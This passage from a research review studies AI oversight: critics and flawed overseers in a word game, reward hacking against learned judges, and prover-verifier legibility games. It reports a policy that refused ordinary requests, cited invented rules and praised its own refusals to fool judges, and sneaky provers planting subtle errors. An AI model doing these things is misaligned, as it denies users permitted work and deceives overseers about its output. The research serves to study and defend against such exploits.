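The policies and critics were lightly fine-tuned versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-2. The team tested each trained policy on 4,096 random games. Each cell below gives the result without the incentive, then with it.

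| Protocol | Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | Robust | 3.29, 3.29 | 3.29, 3.29 | 100%, 100% |
| Direct scoring | Lazy | 3.06, 2.71 | 2.40, 2.30 | 49%, 66% |
| Direct scoring | Negligent | 2.78, 1.73 | 4.22, 4.00 | 43%, 25% |
| Direct scoring | Biased | 2.69, 1.46 | 4.26, 3.94 | 41%, 22% |
| Consultancy | Robust or lazy | 3.11, 3.11 | 1.46, 1.46 | 100%, 100% |
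| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70, 2.35 | 2.10, 2.04 | 71%, 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76, 2.38 | 2.14, 2.12 | 71%, 65% |
| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 2.95, 2.87 | 0.78, 0.80 | 91%, 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60, 2.40 | 1.90, 2.12 | 72%, 65% |

The overseer's scores under direct scoring can't be compared with its scores under the other protocols. Under direct scoring, the overseer estimates the true score. Under consultancy and critiques, its score is the number of targets if it accepted the list and zero if it didn't. This score is usually much lower than the true score, even when the overseer makes no mistakes.

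With a negligent overseer and direct scoring, the incentive lowered the policy's true score by more than a third but the overseer's score by only about 5%. Anyone who watched only the overseer's score would have preferred this policy, at 4.00, to the one trained with a robust overseer, which scored 3.29 and was nearly twice as good. Even when the overseer skipped one bad word instead of two, an incentive half as strong lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by about 0.05.

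The lazy overseer's accuracy rose from 49% to 66% under the incentive because the policy got worse until the low scores it was getting were correct. So accuracy alone isn't the goal. Tzfati and colleagues count a run as a failure when the policy is much worse than the overseer's score suggests. They worry less about a bad policy with a low score, because the score is at least a correct warning.

Where the protocol did not cover the overseer's flaw, the true score levelled off during ordinary training while the overseer's score kept rising. With the incentive, the true score rose and then fell, as in the selection model. The pattern was strongest under direct scoring. An earlier experiment, *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, found something similar by selecting among solutions to mathematics problems. When the reward imitated a weaker model's judgment but slightly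 favoured worse reasoning, the share of correct reasoning could fall without lowering the weaker model's rating. Its author cautions that the setup does not closely resemble realistic problems.

### Flaws of search and flaws of judgment

Under consultancy, which has no critic, the negligent and biased overseers are about equally accurate. Both score 71% without the incentive, and with it the negligent overseer scores 67% and the biased one 65%. Adding a critic under the incentive raises the negligent overseer's accuracy to 91% but leaves the biased overseer's at 65%.

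A critic can help with negligence, which is a flaw of search, by pointing to the right word, since the overseer would recognise the problem if it looked there. This doesn't work for bias, which is a flaw of judgment. A biased overseer already compares the right words but gets the comparison wrong, and it also misjudges any other comparison the critic offers. The over-reliance that Google DeepMind's researchers measured in human fact-checkers is a flaw of judgment too, because those raters saw the assistant's mistaken reasoning and believed it.

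The table gives mixed evidence that a critic partly protects against bias. With a biased overseer, the incentive lowered the policy's true score by 1.23 points under direct scoring, 0.38 under consultancy and 0.20 under critiques. But the team also replaced the language model with a search program that sampled random clues, chose the targets and critiques that would earn the highest reward for each, and kept a clue with the best result. At the search strength that came closest to the trained models' true scores, the incentive lowered the true score from about 2.2 to between 1.1 and 1.2 under all three protocols. With a negligent overseer and critiques, the program's true score was 3.07 with or without the incentive.

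This suggests that the trained policies lost less under consultancy and critiques because they learned to exploit the bias more slowly. Tzfati and colleagues say longer runs might have produced larger effects in those two settings. They also suspect the search program was exploiting noise in the embedding model, so its results may overstate what a language model would find.

They are not optimistic about dealing with bias by other means. If different people have different biases, spreading the work among them could help. If everyone has the same bias, the protocol would have to reward the policy for correcting it, which they think would be difficult. They recommend studying how people's final judgments go wrong, because they expect assistance to help with what people fail to find.

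### How the policy got past the critic

In the runs where the critic covered the overseer's flaw, the overseer was still wrong in 9% of games. This is partly because, under the critiques protocol, the policy learned to name either all six good words as targets or none. The team attributes this to the critic being less likely to hit on a correct objection by chance when there are more targets. When the policy couldn't find a clue for six words, it got more reward by giving an empty list.

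The published averages show how often the strategy worked. If every non-empty list has six targets, the overseer's average score of 0.78 means it accepted a full list in about 13% of games. The reference overseer's average for the same answers was 0.24, so a full list was correct in only about 4%. The nine-percentage-point difference matches the error rate. About two thirds of the full lists the overseer accepted were therefore wrong, and it accepted them because the critic had not found a valid objection in three attempts.

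The clues were nevertheless good, with a true score of 2.95 compared with 3.11 for the robust overseer under consultancy. Presumably a good clue leaves the critic fewer valid objections to find, so giving better clues also helped the policy get past it. The policy's claims about its clues deteriorated far more, and someone who relied on its list of targets would often be misled.

All this happened in ordinary training, and adding the incentive hardly changed it. The policy did learn to exploit what its critic missed, even though the critic was training alongside it. The critic's misses were mostly random, rather than a consistent failure to report one kind of flaw, which may be why the damage to the clues stayed small.

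### Cost

Checking critiques took the overseer much less work. Robust overseers made an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue with direct scoring, 4.52 with consultancy and 2.25 with critiques. The difference matters if each comparison stands for a minute of an expert's time.

The saving came with slower learning. The policy reached a true score of 2.7 after roughly 50 training steps under direct scoring, 200 under consultancy and 300 under critiques. The critiques run had twice as many steps as the direct-scoring run but still ended with a lower true score, 2.95 against 3.29. Each of its steps also took about twice the computing power of a consultancy step, because it trained two models. For the same number of comparisons, the true score rose fastest at first under critiques, but it was soon higher under direct scoring.

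In a larger game, each added word would require more comparisons for direct scoring, while the work of checking critiques would depend only on how many the critic makes. Tzfati and colleagues therefore expect critiques to become relatively more efficient. But a critic limited to three objections would also have more possible problems to choose from, and the policy had already learned to exploit that limit with only four bad words on the board.

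### How far the game carries over

A critic compensates for a negligent overseer because of how the game is coded. Under the critiques protocol, the overseer never goes through the bad words, so negligent and robust overseers behave identically. The team started the duplicate runs with the same random numbers, confirmed that the first few steps were identical, and then stopped them. Training could only show whether a critic would learn to find enough valid objections. The game also doesn't include overseers who skim the critique, as a person who skims an answer may do.

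False objections can do harm in the game only if the overseer is biased. A reader of the post pointed out that a critique can never be too persuasive here, because the best objection names the same bad word that determines the true score. An unbiased overseer can settle any other claim with a single exact comparison, but in longer debates a critic may raise a compelling, hard-to-refute objection to a sound answer. The reader suggested adding neutral words, so that a critic could mislead an overseer with limited time into being too pessimistic. Tzfati replied that the biased overseer already covers objections that are too persuasive, since a bias could make a bad word seem closer to the clue than it is. That is true in principle, but the bias in these runs only made bad words seem further away.

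Each row of results, with or without the incentive, comes from one training run, so the change from 2.95 to 2.87 under critiques may be noise. With the biased overseer and critiques, the incentive slightly raised the reference overseer's score, from 0.22 to 0.27, although it rewards the policy for lowering that score. The team has no explanation for this beyond randomness. The models were also small, and their training had not fully converged.

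The team applied the incentive only to the policy and kept training the critic without rewarding it for withholding criticism. The runs therefore do not test a critic with its own incentive to let flaws through, or a frozen critic, which could not have adapted as the policy learned to name six targets. Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge is a language model, adding a debate opponent during training reduces how often the policy fools the judge.

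The biggest simplification in CodeNames is that the overseer checks every objection exactly. The game's code guarantees this, but nothing does when the judge is a language model. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates about code and logic, recommends that before using debate to assign rewards on a new kind of task, developers measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad, and whether the judge verifies critiques or simply trusts them.

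## Policies trained against learned judges

In the word game, the experimenters wrote the overseers' flaws and could compute the true score of any clue. A language model that judges essays or medical advice has flaws that nobody chose, and no formula gives an essay's true score. To find out whether a policy is exploiting such a judge, researchers usually train the policy on that judge's scores, have a better judge score the same answers, and watch whether the two sets of scores diverge. The weaker judge is called the proxy and the better one the gold judge.

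### The proxy-and-gold method

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The OpenAI team needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better, and the team used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave the policies' answers.

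The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the gold score, using a distance d that measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL). When they sampled many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gain was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves at the start, and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gain peaked later and higher. Penalising drift from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

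Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. If 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, then by this formula twice the gain needs about a trillion.

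The gold judge, whose score these results treat as the truth, is itself a model. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, so results from this setup might not carry over to real raters. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and said the scaling laws might break down once models could.

### Judges that reason before scoring

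Both warnings mattered in an experiment that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) carried out mainly at Meta and reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to many kinds of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The team then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores to serve as training judges.

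Some of the training judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores. Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Preliminary runs had produced answers written to manipulate the judge, so the judges were instructed to treat any such answer as very poor.

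With non-reasoning judges, the results looked like those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, and all of them lost gold score by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. The team also tried a penalty on drift at four strengths with the Llama policy, and none of them prevented it.

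With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again came close to the maximum, but this time the gold score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. From the two curves alone, reasoning judges would appear to solve reward hacking.

Then the team read the outputs. The Llama policy was refusing ordinary requests, citing invented rules that forbade them and vouching for its own refusals. It did this consistently across the hundred or so examples they inspected, including a request for a short essay about good habits, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rules as real. The team rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this exact pattern, and it still failed to notice. (Self-praise is a familiar trick. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it with flattery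 and padding among the known exploits of judges that grade against a list of criteria.)

The selection model can reproduce this outcome. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are honest attempts, 9% use a crude trick that works only on the training judge, and 1% use a shared trick that works on both judges. Both judges accept 70% of honest attempts. The training judge accepts 90% of answers that use either trick, while the gold judge accepts 10% of those that use the crude trick and 90% of those that use the shared one. After 20 rounds, 85% of the answers use the crude trick, and the gold judge's acceptance rate has dropped from 65% to 21%.

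Now suppose a better training judge accepts the crude trick only 20% of the time. After 20 rounds, the gold judge accepts 83% of the answers, up from 65%, but 63% of the answers use the shared trick. The other 37% are honest attempts, compared with 6% under the weaker judge. Even so, the share of honest attempts has fallen by more than half while the gold score has risen.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have made the difference in the real experiment. When the team trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, policies returned to the earlier pattern of high training reward and low gold score. Liu and colleagues infer that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is essential. A less favorable explanation is that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b makes the same mistakes, so outputs that fool one also fool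 the other. Both explanations could be true, and the gold score can't be used to distinguish between them.

### Fooling a judge from outside the experiment

The Llama policy's trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a strong model, in this case GPT-4.1, compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system. The training judge had instead scored one answer at a time, and the training prompts were of a different kind.

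The policy refuses to write essays, yet it ranked near the top for creative writing on a benchmark that many developers use to compare models. It scored 89.6% against the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary open model nine times the policy's size, scored 15.5%.

The transfer was uneven. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics, the same policy scored 39.1% against a different baseline, o3-mini, and the two Qwen policies did worse than the Llama one. The team then trained a Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. This policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, just below OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. It also relied on deception, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had invented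 as requests from the user.

The training judge was a Qwen model that had learned its reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the benchmark judge. The benchmark's other default judge is Google's Gemini 2.5, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track. The result is therefore good evidence that an exploit can survive a change of model, prompts and scoring format, but weaker evidence that it would survive a change of developer.

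### Rubrics as help for a judge

One of the team's follow-up experiments comes close to assisted rating. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each request and gave the rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason. Like a critique, a rubric gives a weaker evaluator a stronger model's guidance on what to look for.

The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Policies trained against the fine-tuned judge still hacked the reward when the judge used rubrics, much as they did when it didn't.

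This counts only partly against critiques. The gold judge wrote each rubric from the request alone, before the policy had answered. Such a rubric can list what a good essay should contain, but it can't include a warning about a trick in the particular answer being graded. A critic reads the answer, so it could notice the trick.

Policies can also exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes policies trained on medical and scientific questions, with a judge deciding whether each answer met each criterion. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger one was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the gold judge for Liu and colleagues. A reference panel of three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic checked the judges' decisions. When a judge found that an answer met a criterion, the researchers counted that decision as wrong only if all three panel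 models rejected it.

In the medical runs, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini. It stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answer never made, and accepted material that was merely on topic. If a stronger judge has the same weaknesses and they only appear less often, it is a poor tool for discovering them.

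The researchers then had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with answers from the original model. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material and lost little by adding errors.

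The danger in assisted rating is that a rater who reads a thorough critique of one kind of flaw may pay less attention to the kinds it leaves out, much as the panel did with the rubric. This is an analogy, since the panel included no people and read no critiques.

### Agreement on a fixed test set

A judge's agreement with trusted labels can be a poor guide to whether developers should train a policy against it, as the judges that Liu and colleagues trained show. Comparing candidates on this agreement is the obvious way to choose one, since developers have to choose before training.

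| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | High |

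The judges' agreement figures did not predict whether a policy would learn a trick that the gold judge could detect. The judge with the best agreement produced policies with low gold scores, and the two 4-billion-parameter judges had opposite outcomes even though their agreement differed by less than a point. A high gold score was not a sign of a good policy either, because the policies that earned one were deceiving the gold judge.

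Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Their reward models differed only in size and amount of training data, whereas the judges in the table also differ in how they produce scores. Perhaps held-out accuracy predicts robustness fairly well among judges of the same design but poorly across designs.

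The mismatch arises because the answers in a fixed test set were not optimised against the judge. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples from the same collection as the judges' training data, with answers from a pool of other models. If none of those answers contained an invented rule, a judge could score perfectly on them and still accept invented rules every time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that, in general, a reward model's measured accuracy may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark. In reinforcement learning, the policy's outputs move further from the benchmark with every step, towards whatever the judge overrates.

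*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a model's accuracy score was a good predictor of how well it picked the best of several sampled answers. For reinforcement learning, the paper calls a good score necessary but not sufficient, and recommends adapting the top model's training recipe to one's own setup rather than simply using that model. In the mathematics runs by Lyu and colleagues, judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting which of them a policy would exploit.

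The same caution applies to critics. McAleese and colleagues measured how many inserted bugs CriticGPT caught in a fixed set of answers.

### Finding flaws that both judges share

If a better training judge pushes a policy towards flaws that the gold judge shares, a rising gold score has to be checked in some other way. Liu and colleagues only had to read the outputs. In the medical experiment, the same three models reversed their preference when the researchers removed the rubric, so it may be enough to ask the same judges a different question.

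Another check uses no judge. The researchers who trained the medical policies sampled answers with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then compared the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so when the judge was GPT-4o-mini, its score did not show that the policy had stopped improving. The check takes little compute and can be used to decide when to stop training. However, the researchers validated it against the panel's rubric scores, so there is no reason to expect it to reveal flaws that the panel misses or the rubric omits.

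Liu and colleagues suggest combining judges and training them on adversarial examples, as later work on reward models does. Combining judges helps only to the extent that their flaws differ. The three panel members came from three companies, but the researchers could not rule out that the panel shared errors with the judges it was checking.

None of these experiments included human raters. The judges worked alone, as in the baseline that Kenton and colleagues use for their debate training. Someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal knows immediately that something is wrong, and would probably not be persuaded by a made-up rule. The exploit that worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might therefore not last long against human raters, with or without a critic.

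People also have weaknesses, and human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted faulty programs that contained nothing so blatant. Experiments that use only learned judges can't measure how many such errors a policy would still get past a rater who has a critic.

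## Training for answers that a weaker checker can follow

Besides giving raters a critic, developers can train the policy to write answers that need less help to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems. They used a small language model as a stand-in for a human reader, hoping that solutions it can check will also be easier for people to check.

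For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by reinforcement learning on correct final answers alone. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's summary, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a checker is most useful.

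In Wen and colleagues' study, a flawed reward made wrong answers more convincing. The reward here was accurate and did not favour persuasion, but it also did nothing to encourage answers that a reader could follow.

### One round of the game

In a prover-verifier game, the prover is the policy and the verifier is a judge. The main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It reads a problem and a solution and gives a score, without writing a critique. A round has three steps:

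1. The team collects solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. A program labels each by comparing its final answer with the known one. The team then trains a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
2. The team freezes the verifier and trains a fresh copy of the initial prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prompt assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role at random. In the sneaky role, the prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
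3. Training stops when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. The new solutions join the collection on which the next verifier trains.

Only this collection changes from one round to the next. To compute the reward, the team takes a batch of solutions written for the same problem in the same role and subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score. Call the result V′. A solution with V′ of zero or less earns −1. Above zero, a solution earns V′ if it suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ if it doesn't. With four invented solutions, the rewards would be:

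| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role | Reward from V′ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Correct, convincing | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct, hard to follow | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The last column is how ordinary RLHF treats a reward model's score, and there the convincing wrong solution earns the most. In the helpful role the same solution earns the least, entirely because the program knows the right answer. (The deterrent is weaker for mildly convincing errors. A wrong solution with V′ of 0.5 loses only 0.5, less than an unconvincing one.)

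The table also suggests why legibility might reduce accuracy, since a correct solution that is hard for the verifier to follow earns no more than a bad one. The team chose this reward deliberately. Under a stricter alternative, a solution earned its verifier score if it suited its role and −2 otherwise, but the helpful and sneaky roles soon developed different styles, which a verifier could tell apart without checking any mathematics. Under the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart easily in the first round but hardly at all by the last.

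OpenAI published two sneaky answers to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second answer is correct, but the problem is misread. Each new verifier trains on the wrong solutions from earlier rounds, so old tricks stop working and the prover has to find new ones. The game deliberately uses a policy's tendency to move from one of the checker's blind spots to the next.

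Later flaws were generally more localised. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion stayed clearly faulty, but the average portion improved. But one round 3 solution that the verifier scored highly assigns 11 days to November, an error few human readers would miss.

### How well people could check the solutions

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions without a calculator or scratch paper. The team excluded four who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Each prover supplied up to one correct and one wrong solution per problem. In each round, the team left out about a third of the problems because a prover solved them in either all or none of 128 attempts.

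Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were as accurate as they had been on solutions from the starting model, which had been trained partly on human-written mathematics. The game therefore kept solutions about as legible as they were at the start, while the model got better at solving problems.

According to OpenAI's summary, training for legibility improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They note that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when its answers were less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

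The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. Contractors judged fewer of them correctly in later rounds, which suggests that flaws harder for the verifier to spot are also harder for people. But the evidence comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, although practice should have made them more accurate. If the result holds, a sneaky prover could supply training data for critics, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest. Its errors might resemble a model's own mistakes more closely than the bugs CriticGPT's contractors inserted by hand do.

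More recent models also vary in how useful their reasoning is to weaker ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how often small models reached the right answer when given the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 12 open models, a model's own accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how useful its reasoning was to the small models. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so strong models need not be hard to follow. The comparison doesn't show that training for accuracy caused the difference. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied training directly and found that reinforcement learning on verifiable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, though the effect depends strongly on the training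 data.

### Further attacks on the verifier

One model played both roles, so the sneaky role might have performed poorly in later rounds only because it shared weights with the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to attack the verifier. One used the main reward, another the stricter alternative, and a third the verifier's score alone.

The attackers generally needed more training steps to beat verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues describe these tests as far from complete, and an attacker with a larger budget might still have succeeded.

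A larger verifier was not always better. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover solved problems well but its solutions were not very legible. The team suspects that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, the same problem would arise when developers use one model as both policy and critic. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and the prover produced rambling nonsense. In both cases, the team could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

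*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test, with no training involved, in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to difficult science questions and told to defend wrong ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5, acting as verifier over up to 12 rounds of discussion, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. According to the paper, these rates are not an upper bound on what an adaptive prover could achieve. Under the selection model, training would make such successful defences more common.

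### Easy to check and easy to catch

Kirchner and colleagues divide checkability into two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Legibility removes blind spots only if it improves soundness, since an answer can be pleasant to check even when its errors are no easier to catch.

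Completeness still helps. In the selection model, a flaw that raters accept at a rate of 0.8 dies out if clearer writing raises the acceptance rate of correct answers from 0.7 to 0.9. But the policy may give its flawed answers the same clear layout. If that raises their acceptance rate to 0.95, the flaw still spreads, but more slowly. The ratio of flawed to correct answers grows about threefold over 20 rounds, compared with 14-fold without the clearer writing.

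The main human study can't rule this out, because it reports only one accuracy figure, averaged over correct and wrong solutions. Contractors might have become better at accepting correct solutions, at rejecting wrong ones, or at both.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version in which the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only by the verifier's score. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and the team then added labelled solutions from that round to the next verifier's training data. The verifier became harder to fool, as the prover generally took longer to reach this point in later rounds and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 training steps. But this brought no clear benefit to the ten pilot contractors who judged the solutions, whose accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds.

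The theory offers only limited reassurance. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness both hold exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and nothing guarantees that training real models will reach the equilibrium. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study a more general form of the game, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides, and show that for some problems an equilibrium may fail to give a valid proof system even though a valid system exists.

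Hammond and Adam-Day also contrast a verifier that is usually right with one that no wrong answer is likely to fool. Most machine learning aims for the first, but such a verifier can still accept a rare kind of faulty program every time.

A sneaky role can also attack completeness. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adapts the game to a model that searches for evidence and another that answers from it. The sneaky searcher looks for evidence that is sufficient but so difficult that the answering model wrongly declines to answer. This trains the answering model to recognise good evidence, but the sneaky searcher is not rewarded for finding misleading evidence.

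### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method exaggerated the legibility tax because the prover had to work out its answer and present it clearly in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They also worried that pressure on a model's own reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) raises the related concern that reasoning may become less informative to a monitor simply because the same model also writes the rewarded output.

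Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b, only for correctness and then froze it. A translator, built from the same base model, rewrote each solution for a smaller verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it had access to the right answer and argued for a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
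|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax nearly disappeared. The single prover did far worse than in the original study, but Kim and Lee used different models and a different learning algorithm, changed the reward, and told the sneaky prover the right answer. They also acknowledge that the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which might explain much of its loss.

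Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is less clear whether the translations were easier to check. They observe that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The final faithful translation calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The final sneaky translation has the same two steps and gives 126. A hurried reader could easily prefer the wrong version because its answer matches the last calculation. This is only one example, but it shows how a solution can look like a clear proof while leaving out a step the reader needs.

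Faithfulness also means that when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the translator has to present a wrong answer. Ideally, the translation would make the error easy to see, but the reward does little to encourage this. Translations with below-average verifier scores earn −2. Above-average translations of a wrong answer earn the negative of their normalised score, and because that score is always below 2 in a batch of four, they always earn more than below-average ones. Among the above-average translations, however, the most convincing earn less than the mildly convincing.

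### Tasks without an answer key

Both versions of the game rely on ground-truth labels throughout. The verifier trains on them, and they ensure that the helpful role loses reward for convincing errors and that the sneaky role earns reward only for errors.

If a developer replaced the answer key with human raters' verdicts, any kind of wrong solution that the raters accepted would be labelled "correct." The verifier would learn to score such solutions highly, and the helpful prover would earn reward for writing them. The sneaky prover would not expose the problem, because it earns nothing for solutions labelled correct. Giving the raters a critic would reduce bad labels, but nothing in the training would correct for flaws that the assisted raters still missed.

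The grading program checked only the final number against the answer key, so it counted a solution as correct even if faulty reasoning had led to the right number. This may matter little in grade-school arithmetic, but for a legal argument or a medical recommendation, the reasoning is much of what a rater has to judge.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier without ground-truth labels might rely on whether a model's answers agree with one another, or on how convincing they are. But a policy can be consistently wrong, and a policy that learns to fool a judge does so by being convincing. Debate training needs no ground-truth labels because the judge's verdict sets the reward.

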